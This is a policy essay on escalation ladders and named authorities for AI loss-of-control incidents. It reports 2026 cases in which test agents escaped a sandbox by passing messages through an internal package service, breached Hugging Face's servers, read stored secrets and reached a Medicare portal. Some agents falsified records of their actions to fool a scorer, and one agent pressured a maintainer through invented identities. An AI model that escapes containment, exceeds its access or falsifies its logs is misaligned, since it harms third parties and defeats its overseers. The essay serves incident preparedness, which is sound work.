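# Escalation Plans and Named Authorities for AI Loss-of-Control Incidents

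## What loss of control means and what an escalation plan contains

In an escalation plan, organisations agree in advance who will do what as an emergency worsens. The plan lists warning signs, ranks them by seriousness, and gives specific people the job of raising the alarm and the authority to act on it. Nuclear operators, health agencies and civil defence services have long kept such plans. Governments and AI companies have begun to consider them for AI, especially for cases where the people who run a system can no longer control it.

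The argument for writing the plan early is mostly about time. Some questions are slow to settle for reasons that have little to do with technology. May an engineer ring a ministry before the company's lawyers have cleared the call? Does any minister have the legal power to order a data centre to cut off a customer? Should an allied government hear a rumour tonight or a confirmed account next week? People can argue over each of these for days, and a fast incident may not leave them days. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects complete improvisation to take too long in an AI crisis and argues that ready-made options would let states move quickly. Participants reached a similar view in the drills behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*: they put pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities. (A tabletop exercise is a drill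 in which officials talk through a scenario that unfolds in timed steps.)

### Where the definitions draw the line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, defines loss of control as a scenario in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and getting them back under control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the access to do harm. The report distinguishes such scenarios from the everyday misbehaviour of current systems, which sometimes produce unintended outputs.

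It also concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which a system works against oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they no longer have meaningful oversight. An escalation plan suits the active kind far better, because when people hand over decisions gradually, there is no event that anyone can declare an incident.

The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery is possible but very hard and expensive. The 2026 wording includes those cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase and explicitly includes cases where people cede control passively.

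RAND, a US research organisation, uses a different definition. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not depend on how hard it is to recover. Suppose an AI system copies itself to rented servers on a Friday night, and engineers find and delete every copy by Monday. This plausibly counts as loss of control under RAND's definition, since oversight failed and the consequences could have been catastrophic, but it does not count under the Safety Report's, because regaining control took only a weekend's work.

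Other texts set a lower threshold for loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 lists a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions as a loss-of-control scenario. Taken literally, both texts cover events that already happen. Stix and colleagues give two examples. In one, a coding system wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser), bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

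Their answer was to stop looking for one line and sort the cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three degrees came out of this:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses. That figure is a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation; the original set $1 billion as the point at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event.
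- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

None of the 12 was classed as deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that writers on the subject do not use "loss of control" for such events, and they exclude deviation from the rest of their analysis.

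The sorting is useful, but a plan should not use the same measure. Stix and colleagues lacked separate estimates for persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, and their graph in effect shows only one measurement. An AI system that had hidden copies of itself in a dozen countries but done nothing else so far would score near zero on cost, yet be about as persistent as a system can be. They acknowledge something close to this when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which control may be gone before any damage appears. Damage estimates also tend to arrive too late for an officer who has to decide in the middle of the night.

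### Why the choice decides how often a plan comes out of the drawer

A plan that used the Safety Report's definition as its activation threshold might go unused for years, while its phone numbers went out of date and the people it names changed jobs. If the threshold were instead a literal reading of the European code, the duty officer could be declaring emergencies over deleted databases. Stix and colleagues worry about this second failure, which they describe as "crying wolf", because repeated alarms over small events lead officials to regard the whole subject as speculative. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarizes the same work, adds that confusing the degrees of loss of control risks overreaction to minor failures and under-preparation for serious crises.

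In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) deliberately adopts the 2026 Safety Report's narrow definition to limit his framework to catastrophic cases, which he thinks merit different treatment and urgency. The definition covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and he treats these separately. Responders need a plan for the extremely costly cases. No response plan will help if regaining control is impossible, and the only useful work is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that it would be costly instead.

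The Safety Report's strict definition of *loss of control* suits a study of catastrophe but is too narrow for a plan that people must operate. People need practice to carry out a procedure well, and a severe case may well look minor in its first hours. A workable plan therefore uses one escalation scale for both severe and lesser cases. *Loss of control* keeps its strict meaning and applies only at the top of the scale. A lesser case, in which a system exceeds its limits but people can stop it with tolerable harm and disruption, is a *partial loss of control*. Most real uses of the plan will involve these lesser cases.

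### The parts of a plan

An office fire plan has nearly everything an AI plan needs. The AI examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Office fire | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | How serious the situation is, on a fixed scale | "Investigate", then "evacuate" | "Inside the developer's systems", then "outside them" |
| Trigger | The observable condition that obliges someone to declare a level | Smoke in two rooms | An agent reaches a server beyond its permitted network |
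| Declaring officer | Who decides that a level has been reached | The floor warden | The developer's duty safety lead; higher up, a national official |
| Actions | What happens at that level, and who may order it | The warden empties the building | The developer suspends the agent's passwords and keys |
| Notifications | Who must hear, by what deadline, with what minimum content | Reception rings the fire brigade at once | The developer informs the national authority within a fixed number of hours |
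| Stand-down | The test for returning to a lower level | The fire officer has searched the building | Investigators have accounted for every copy of the model |

The series of levels is called the *escalation ladder*. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), for example, proposes a ladder that runs from 0 to 5. A *named authority* is an office or person the plan designates in advance to declare a level or order an action. The declaring officer is therefore one of several named authorities, who may have different powers. For example, a warden who can order a building evacuated usually can't close the street.

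An *automatic stop*, like a sprinkler, takes effect when a preset condition is met, without a new human decision. It is useful wherever an incident could develop faster than the people watching it can respond, though it will sometimes trigger when nothing is seriously wrong. A plan that records only damage will omit *near misses*, which are events that did little or no harm but revealed a failure that could have done much more, such as a small fire that leads someone to discover a locked emergency exit.

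The trigger is probably the hardest part of an escalation plan to write. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation has to come early enough for containment and a shared response to do any good. Incident managers usually work through detection, verification, response and recovery, in that order, and may be tempted to wait for verification before telling anyone. The trigger therefore has to rest on something a duty officer can observe while the cause is still in dispute.

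Stand-down tends to get less attention than it deserves. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which halts the incident, and threat neutralization, which removes its source. He argues that responders who relax containment before neutralizing the threat have to start over. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other machines, so the plan needs to state a test for standing down. The test also protects the officer in charge from pressure to return servers too early.

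### Who has a part to play

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, will often see trouble first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this information private. An escalation plan that starts only when a government ministry gets involved therefore starts late. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that these developers should identify, respond to and report.

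*Cloud providers* rent out the data centres on which models run. Gruetzemacher lists data centres and networks among the things a runaway system would need to survive, so these companies have some of the most effective ways to shut one down, though they may know little about what a customer is running. *Outside evaluators* are independent organisations that test models, and they can check a developer's account of events if they have enough access. *AI security institutes* are government bodies with technical staff who can judge whether the evidence is alarming.

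Legal power mostly sits with ministries and regulators, and arrangements differ a good deal between countries. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the federal AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and authorities. Foreign governments are also involved because servers and users are spread across countries. Each country needs a *contact point*, an office that sends and receives incident notifications at any hour.

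The parameters of an *open-weight model* are public, so anyone may hold a copy and the developer cannot recall it. This leaves the response without one of these actors.

### The diagnosis of 2025, and the case against bothering

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues found that most of these elements were missing. AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and no clear thresholds defined when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Containment might fail completely if a system gained significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues asked developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and governments to agree on a shared definition of loss of control and consider mandatory reporting. The following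 chapters examine how far these findings still hold.

A sceptic can fairly object that escalation plans prepare for something nobody can define or has seen. Stix and colleagues concede that definitions differ. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want governments to treat loss of control as a security priority, but they call it "hypothetical" and accept that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for it. The Safety Report records that some experts think the severe scenarios are implausible, either because they believe AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch them.

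The most careful audit of the evidence gives sceptics some support. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They checked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the full scope of the property, and had a result that would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", and no property rated higher. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two available studies had opposing results. The evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was, on balance, against models having it.

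This verdict offers limited reassurance because it rates the quality and direction of the evidence without giving a probability, and it covers systems only up to mid-2025. Responsible researchers may also refuse to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so the evidence could stay limited even if the danger grew. Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak plausibility does not justify inaction.

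The case for a plan does not depend on severe incidents, because partial losses of control already happen. The wiped database and the unrequested purchase were small ones, and the incidents of 2026 gave responders more to do. Each time, somebody has to notice the problem, judge how bad it is, cut off access and decide whom to tell, whether or not there is a plan. The sceptic's case is stronger for the most severe incidents, where preparation means standing legal powers and expensive infrastructure. Uuk and colleagues themselves caution regulators with limited resources against diverting them from risks with stronger evidence.

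## What the incidents of 2026 showed about warning and delay

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. About three weeks earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People regained control both times, so these were partial losses of control. The incidents matter to anyone writing an escalation plan because people caused much of the delay. Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs and let the tests continue, and the Australian government was not notified of the intrusion into its own system for twelve weeks.

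### The warnings inside OpenAI

The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which they used to leave messages for one another and to get out of the sandbox.

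OpenAI described its missed warnings in a technical report on 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw one of the other agents then in training use a message board of this kind, and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for open connections on a network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

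That advice is easier to criticise now than it was then. Models in a hacking test produce traffic that looks like hacking, and researchers would soon lose patience with a responder who halted every such test. But the responders had also found agents cooperating when they should have been isolated from one another, which was not part of the test.

Another chance came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory and taken it down. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered,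 although responders had identified it eight days before the outage investigation.

The monitoring raised the alarm twice before the breach, and both times the response addressed only the immediate technical problem. OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but it is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight. Another alert would have helped only if someone had been required to act on it. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it is now also writing severity-based triggers and specifying who may pause or terminate an activity.

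### Two companies, one attack

The table follows the ten days from the attack to OpenAI's public statement, using the companies' own accounts.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents run commands on its production servers | Unaware |
| 13 July | Cuts off the agents' access | Unaware |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out | Unaware of its own part |
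| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, which is worried about its data as a customer | Knows of the attack but does not connect it with its tests |
| 19 July | | Receives a security alert and begins stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Recognises the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Makes a public statement |

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, places the detection "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal account that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. The start is also a little uncertain. Hugging Face's later analysis dates the hacking from 9 July, according to the Washington Examiner's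 *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response somewhat. The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several clusters.

When the responders tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Few plans would have foreseen this obstacle. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, and now advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

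On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact about the attack, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. They found out three days later, more or less by accident. OpenAI's staff were investigating what looked like a separate problem when they came across some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that the two investigations concerned one incident when Hugging Face replied that the credentials were already gone, according to Willison's reconstruction from a talk OpenAI gave in August (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face had also come across the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. An office that had received both OpenAI's findings of 5 July and Hugging Face's report might have made the connection sooner, if each company had given it enough technical detail.

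Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which two people said that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post. If so, the company waited four days to tell the victim. OpenAI's dates are probably more accurate, because its account is more detailed and a customer's enquiry on 17 July is consistent with the company not yet knowing, but they have not been independently checked. OpenAI invited in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on the agents' conduct, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation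 process. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was an adviser to OpenAI's side.

The incident continued after it was recognised. On 19 July the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In the meantime, the agents gained more control of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack had stopped. They later found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July, so standing down on 23 July would have been six days too early.

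### No government office had the job

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and, according to Reuters, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. A criminal complaint brings in investigators, but it does not make anyone responsible for judging how serious an AI incident is or for warning other developers. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) did not name any government body it had informed. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing and complained that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. They had no defined role in the response and were asking for information after the event.

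The law may not have required OpenAI to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Each of these conditions is open to argument. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

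The METR and Redwood investigation supplied some of the missing facts on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. The agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, so a lawyer could still dispute whether they had deceived the developer. The evidence arrived five weeks after OpenAI's public statement. A reporting duty that depends on such evidence cannot give early warning, because someone has to investigate before anyone knows whether the duty applies.

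The people involved also disagreed about what kind of event it was. OpenAI's on-call staff treated the June alert as part of a test. In July the responders handled a compromised software service, and the public statement called the whole affair an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face dealt with it as an intrusion, while METR and Redwood investigated a "misalignment incident", meaning one in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. These descriptions are all reasonable, but each means that a different team gets the news, and OpenAI admits that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories. The breach would plausibly count as loss of control under RAND's definition, but it did not reach the threshold set in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

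Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including ones like this breach, could allow relaxed reporting timelines, with a rapid response from law enforcement and others reserved for the few most severe. Where a full report would interfere with containment, they suggest that the law require only a simple notice at first. This approach seems sensible for the Hugging Face breach, where the damage was limited, but less so given what was known on 17 July, when nobody had yet established whose agents were responsible or what else they had reached.

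### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has a simpler timeline and a longer delay. An agent gained access on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Because OpenAI's awareness is dated only to "August", it took the company somewhere between 44 and 74 days to find out, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the government received notice.

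A reporting deadline that runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident could have removed at most 40 of the 84 days. Better detection would have been needed to remove the rest. The delay after OpenAI became aware is still harder to excuse. By August it had been through the Hugging Face incident, had outside advisers at work, and should have known that the owner of a system wants to hear about an intrusion quickly. Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but the Medicare dates suggest that OpenAI knew first and the government depended on it for the news.

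### Disclosure in instalments

Between 30 July and about 19 September, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that had happened during tests. In July, nobody could have said whether the Hugging Face attack came from one company's weak sandbox or from a problem across the industry, because the evidence came out over the next two months as each developer made its own disclosure. The Medicare access came before the Hugging Face attack, but the Australian government learned of the access eight weeks after Hugging Face publicly disclosed its intrusion.

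Information also came out in stages within a single case. On 21 July OpenAI described one attack. A week later it added that the models had used other people's exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four further services, and into a few more accounts during other tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the message board first became public in a conference talk on 5 August, 39 days after OpenAI's responders had identified it. The 27 June decision to let the test continue appeared in the 26 August report and became the basis for Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another developer running similar tests in July would have benefited from knowing that agents could communicate through a shared package service. By contrast, JFrog received a report about the software flaw within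 about a day of its discovery, because software companies have an established way to report flaws to one another.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a good deal that it might have kept quiet and for giving outside investigators over a thousand unredacted records. But depending on a company's goodwill has drawbacks. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. They also say that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. An investigator with a legal right of access would feel less of this pressure.

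### How long each step took

| Case, and whose delay | Event to detection | Detection to notice to those affected | Detection to notice to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach: Hugging Face | Same day to 4 days | Public disclosure after 3 to 5 days | At most 5 days, to law enforcement |
| Hugging Face breach: OpenAI | 8 days to the alert, 9 to recognising the link | Same day as it recognised the link | Unknown |
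| Other accounts used in that breach: OpenAI | At most 11 days for one account, unknown for the rest | Dates unknown; notices still going out on 28 July | Unknown |
| Medicare portal: OpenAI | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | The same notice, since the portal is the government's |

How quickly OpenAI notified Hugging Face depends on what counts as detection. The notice was same-day by one measure, but it came 15 days after the administrator-level compromise that responders found on 5 July and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. A company that counts from when it became certain will nearly always seem prompt, so an escalation plan has to say which observation counts as detection.

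None of these intervals is a good forecast for a severe event. The table leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. The agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to get a better test result, and the investigators found no sign that the agents had tampered with their records to deceive people. A system trying to hide from its developer could take far longer to find. But if an attack caused obvious damage, people might report it much sooner.

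It is also unclear how much the responders contributed to ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, but could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day, after the activity against it had already fallen sharply.

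## Dividing the ladder into levels

An official who hears "Level 3" should picture roughly the same situation as the person who said it. Whether they do depends on what the levels measure. A ladder can rank incidents by the harm they have done, by how much control people still have over the system, or by the response they need. The same event can rank high on one measure and low on another. The last event in the table is invented, and the ratings are rough judgements.

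| Event | Harm done | Control lost | Response needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system wipes a company's production database | High, for that company | Low: the user can close the program | Medium: someone has to restore the data |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Medium: stolen credentials and a large clean-up | High: the agents act on another company's servers and their developer does not know | Medium: two companies cut off access and replace credentials |
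| An agent copies itself to forty rented servers, all with one cloud company, and then sits idle | None so far | High: the developer cannot stop the copies | Low: the cloud company deletes them in minutes |

Harm is the easiest measure to explain, because it lets a minister compare an AI incident with a flood or a power cut. But a harm scale, such as Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, would put the forty idle copies at the bottom.

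If incidents are ranked by the response they need, everybody knows from the level what to do. But the officer has to know the remedy before choosing the level, and in the first hours people are usually still working that out. A serious failure can also look minor if it is easy to fix. If the agent had spread its copies across forty companies, it would have been rated far higher for much the same behaviour.

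The degree of control is probably the best basis for an AI ladder, because a developer can often tell early on where an agent is running and whether it still stops on command. But a system that hides well will seem better controlled than it is, and the level does not measure the damage.

### Scales proposed for AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, rank the evidence that AI systems in general are slipping out of control. They watch for seven *indicators*, which are behaviours such as deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition (obtaining access, data or money without permission). In this shortened version of their scale, "production" means real use rather than research or testing.

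| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, white, baseline | No signs in research, testing or production |
| 1, green, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, yellow, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, orange, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
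| 4, red, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, black, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 also depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, as Verma, one of the three authors, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026).

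The summer's incidents were the scale's first real test. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated them Level 2 because they had reached production systems and all showed unauthorised resource acquisition. Higher ratings would have been equally defensible. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face breach, which meets a condition for Level 3, and three in a case from the UK AI Security Institute, which meets a condition for Level 4. In the latter case, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. But the maintainer refused the code, so nothing irreversible had happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not make clear whether meeting one condition is enough for a level, and their conditions sometimes conflict with their own test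 of reversibility.

This matters less for the scale's main purpose, providing a standing warning level like the UK's terrorism threat level. A standing level can prompt a government to check its preparations, but it cannot guide a duty officer dealing with one agent on one server. The United States' former colour-coded national terror alert had a similar weakness. Knake recalls in *No, the White House Did Not Create a Color Coded Alert System* that a bomb threat to New York's financial sector would leave West Coast seaports paying overtime for guard patrols. The Obama administration replaced the alert with specific warnings.

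Gruetzemacher proposes three classes for individual incidents and defines them by the response each one merits:

- **Class 0** does not merit more than trivial restrictions on critical infrastructure. Responders may disrupt a single data centre at most.
- **Class 1** merits nontrivial restrictions.
- **Class 2** merits a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure.

Gruetzemacher concedes that the lines between the classes are "grey" and intends them to mark rough order-of-magnitude differences in the severity of the response. He expects few incidents to fall just above the first line, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond it. That seems plausible, but Class 1 is still very wide, running from closing a few computing clusters to disrupting networks broadly. Very different people would have authority over those decisions. The classes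 also include no signs for a duty officer to look for, because he leaves detection and verification out of his framework. They work better for planners to sort responses in advance than as levels for someone to declare.

### How older scales are built

US nuclear power plants use four emergency classes. *Emergency Classification*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the condition for declaring each class and the purpose of declaring it. An *unusual event* could reduce the plant's safety, and declaring it ensures that operating staff are ready. An *alert* means that events have substantially reduced safety or could do so. Emergency workers stand by, and authorities outside the plant receive current information. In a *site area emergency*, major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will. Staff report to the response centres, and the people who would evacuate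 the neighbourhood go to their posts. A *general emergency* means that serious core damage has happened or soon will, or that staff have lost physical control of the plant. Declaring it starts planned protective measures.

Two features of these classes would carry over well to AI. Operators can declare a class based on what is likely to happen next, without waiting for a release of radiation. Also, much of the work a declaration triggers is getting people in position for the class above it, so declaring early causes fairly little disruption.

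The *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes a tool for telling the public how significant an event was. The scale has seven levels, and severity rises about tenfold with each. Raters consider the effect on people and the environment, the effect on the barriers that hold radiation in, and *defence in depth*, meaning the layers of safeguards that remain. Because of the last criterion, a near miss can receive a rating even if nobody was hurt. Countries rate events in hindsight, and the IAEA advises against using INES to trigger an emergency response.

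The US cyber incident severity schema of 2016 has six levels and is part of Presidential Policy Directive 41, which divides the work of responding to cyberattacks among federal agencies. According to SecurityWeek, Level 0 covers unsubstantiated or inconsequential events, and a Level 1 incident is unlikely to affect public health or national security. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, gives the wording of the higher levels. A Level 2 incident "may impact" public health, national security or one of several other interests. A Level 3 incident is "likely to result in a demonstrable impact", and a Level 4 incident is likely to result in a "significant" one. A Level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Incidents at Level 3 or above count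 as significant and trigger federal coordination, according to the White House fact sheet held by The American Presidency Project.

The one important boundary in this schema is between Levels 2 and 3, because the government starts its coordination procedures at Level 3. In the week the White House published the schema, experts disagreed about which side of that boundary the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee fell on. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experts* quoted Herb Lin of Stanford, who put the theft between orange and red (Levels 3 and 4), and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who leaned towards yellow (Level 2).

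A method for assigning incidents to the numbered levels was slow to develop. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, criticized the directive for giving no standard way to rank incidents. CISA calculates scores from federal agencies' reports and aligns those scores with the schema's levels, but its draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) still listed a national scoring process as future work, about nine years after the directive. An AI ladder should come with worked examples from the start, even if they are crude.

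### How many levels

The right number of levels depends partly on how long people have to choose. INES can have seven because raters work after the event. A nuclear plant operator, who has to choose during the event, has four classes. US sites that process nuclear fuel or handle nuclear materials use only two, *alert* and *site area emergency*, depending on whether a release would require protective action outside the site.

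The case for few levels is that they are easier for tired people to remember and leave fewer boundaries to argue about. The direction of the numbering can also confuse people. Knake points out that DEFCON 1 is the highest state of US military readiness while a Category 5 hurricane is the worst kind, so an AI ladder should give its levels names as well as numbers.

Having many levels allows a response proportionate to the incident. If declaring the next level brings in ministers and closes networks, an officer with a moderately worrying case will hesitate to declare it. A middle level gives that officer a reasonable option. For this reason, Gruetzemacher's Class 1 probably needs to be split into at least two levels.

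A sensible rule is to keep a boundary between levels only if crossing it changes who must act or what they must do. For AI loss-of-control incidents, this seems to give four or five levels.

### Severity and confidence

The cyber schema uses one number to express both how bad an incident is and how sure anyone is about it. Level 3 differs from Level 2 mainly in likelihood ("likely" instead of "may"), while Level 4 has the same likelihood as Level 3 but a greater impact. This leaves no obvious level for a small chance of a disaster. Segal chose yellow because nobody yet knew how the leaked emails would affect the election, which is a point about uncertainty. If he and Lin had rated severity and confidence separately, they might have found that they disagreed less than it seemed.

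Early AI incidents will often look like this, so a ladder should have a separate confidence rating. The ratings *suspected*, *probable* and *confirmed* are enough.

The IAEA reached a similar solution for INES after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In the first days, raters could be sure of Level 3 on defence in depth, because the reactors had no cooling. They did not know how far the cores had melted or how much radiation had escaped, so the true rating could have been anywhere from Level 3 to Level 7. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) suggests that officials in this position announce "at least Level 3" and explain what they are trying to find out. It also warns that frequent changes of rating can make the public think nobody understands the situation. This is a good reason to be careful in public statements, but people working on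 the response should expect the rating to change.

A confidence rating may lead responders to treat "Level 4, suspected" as a reason to wait. A plan can guard against this by making the duty to tell people depend on the level alone. Low confidence would then justify withholding only the measures that are hard to undo.

### An illustrative ladder

The five levels below are illustrative and have no official standing. They rank incidents by how much control remains, and each boundary marks a change in who has to act. "Developer" here means whoever was running the system, which for an open-weight model may be a customer or a hobbyist.

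| Level | What has happened | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked | The system tries to exceed its limits and a safeguard stops it | The safeguard already has |
| 2. Inside | The system gets past a safeguard but stays within the developer's own systems | The developer |
| 3. Outside | The system acts without permission on other people's computers, accounts or staff | The developer, while those affected check for damage |
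| 4. Beyond the developer | The system, or a copy, runs where the developer cannot stop it | A cloud company, another outsider or one government |
| 5. Beyond one country | Stopping the system takes several governments, or nobody knows how to do it at tolerable cost | Several governments together, or possibly nobody |

Level 1 is **a blocked attempt inside a test**, such as an agent trying to open an internet connection and being stopped by the firewall. The developer records the attempt and checks that the firewall would also stop a more sophisticated one. Most such cases will end there, but they keep the procedure in use. US nuclear plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*.

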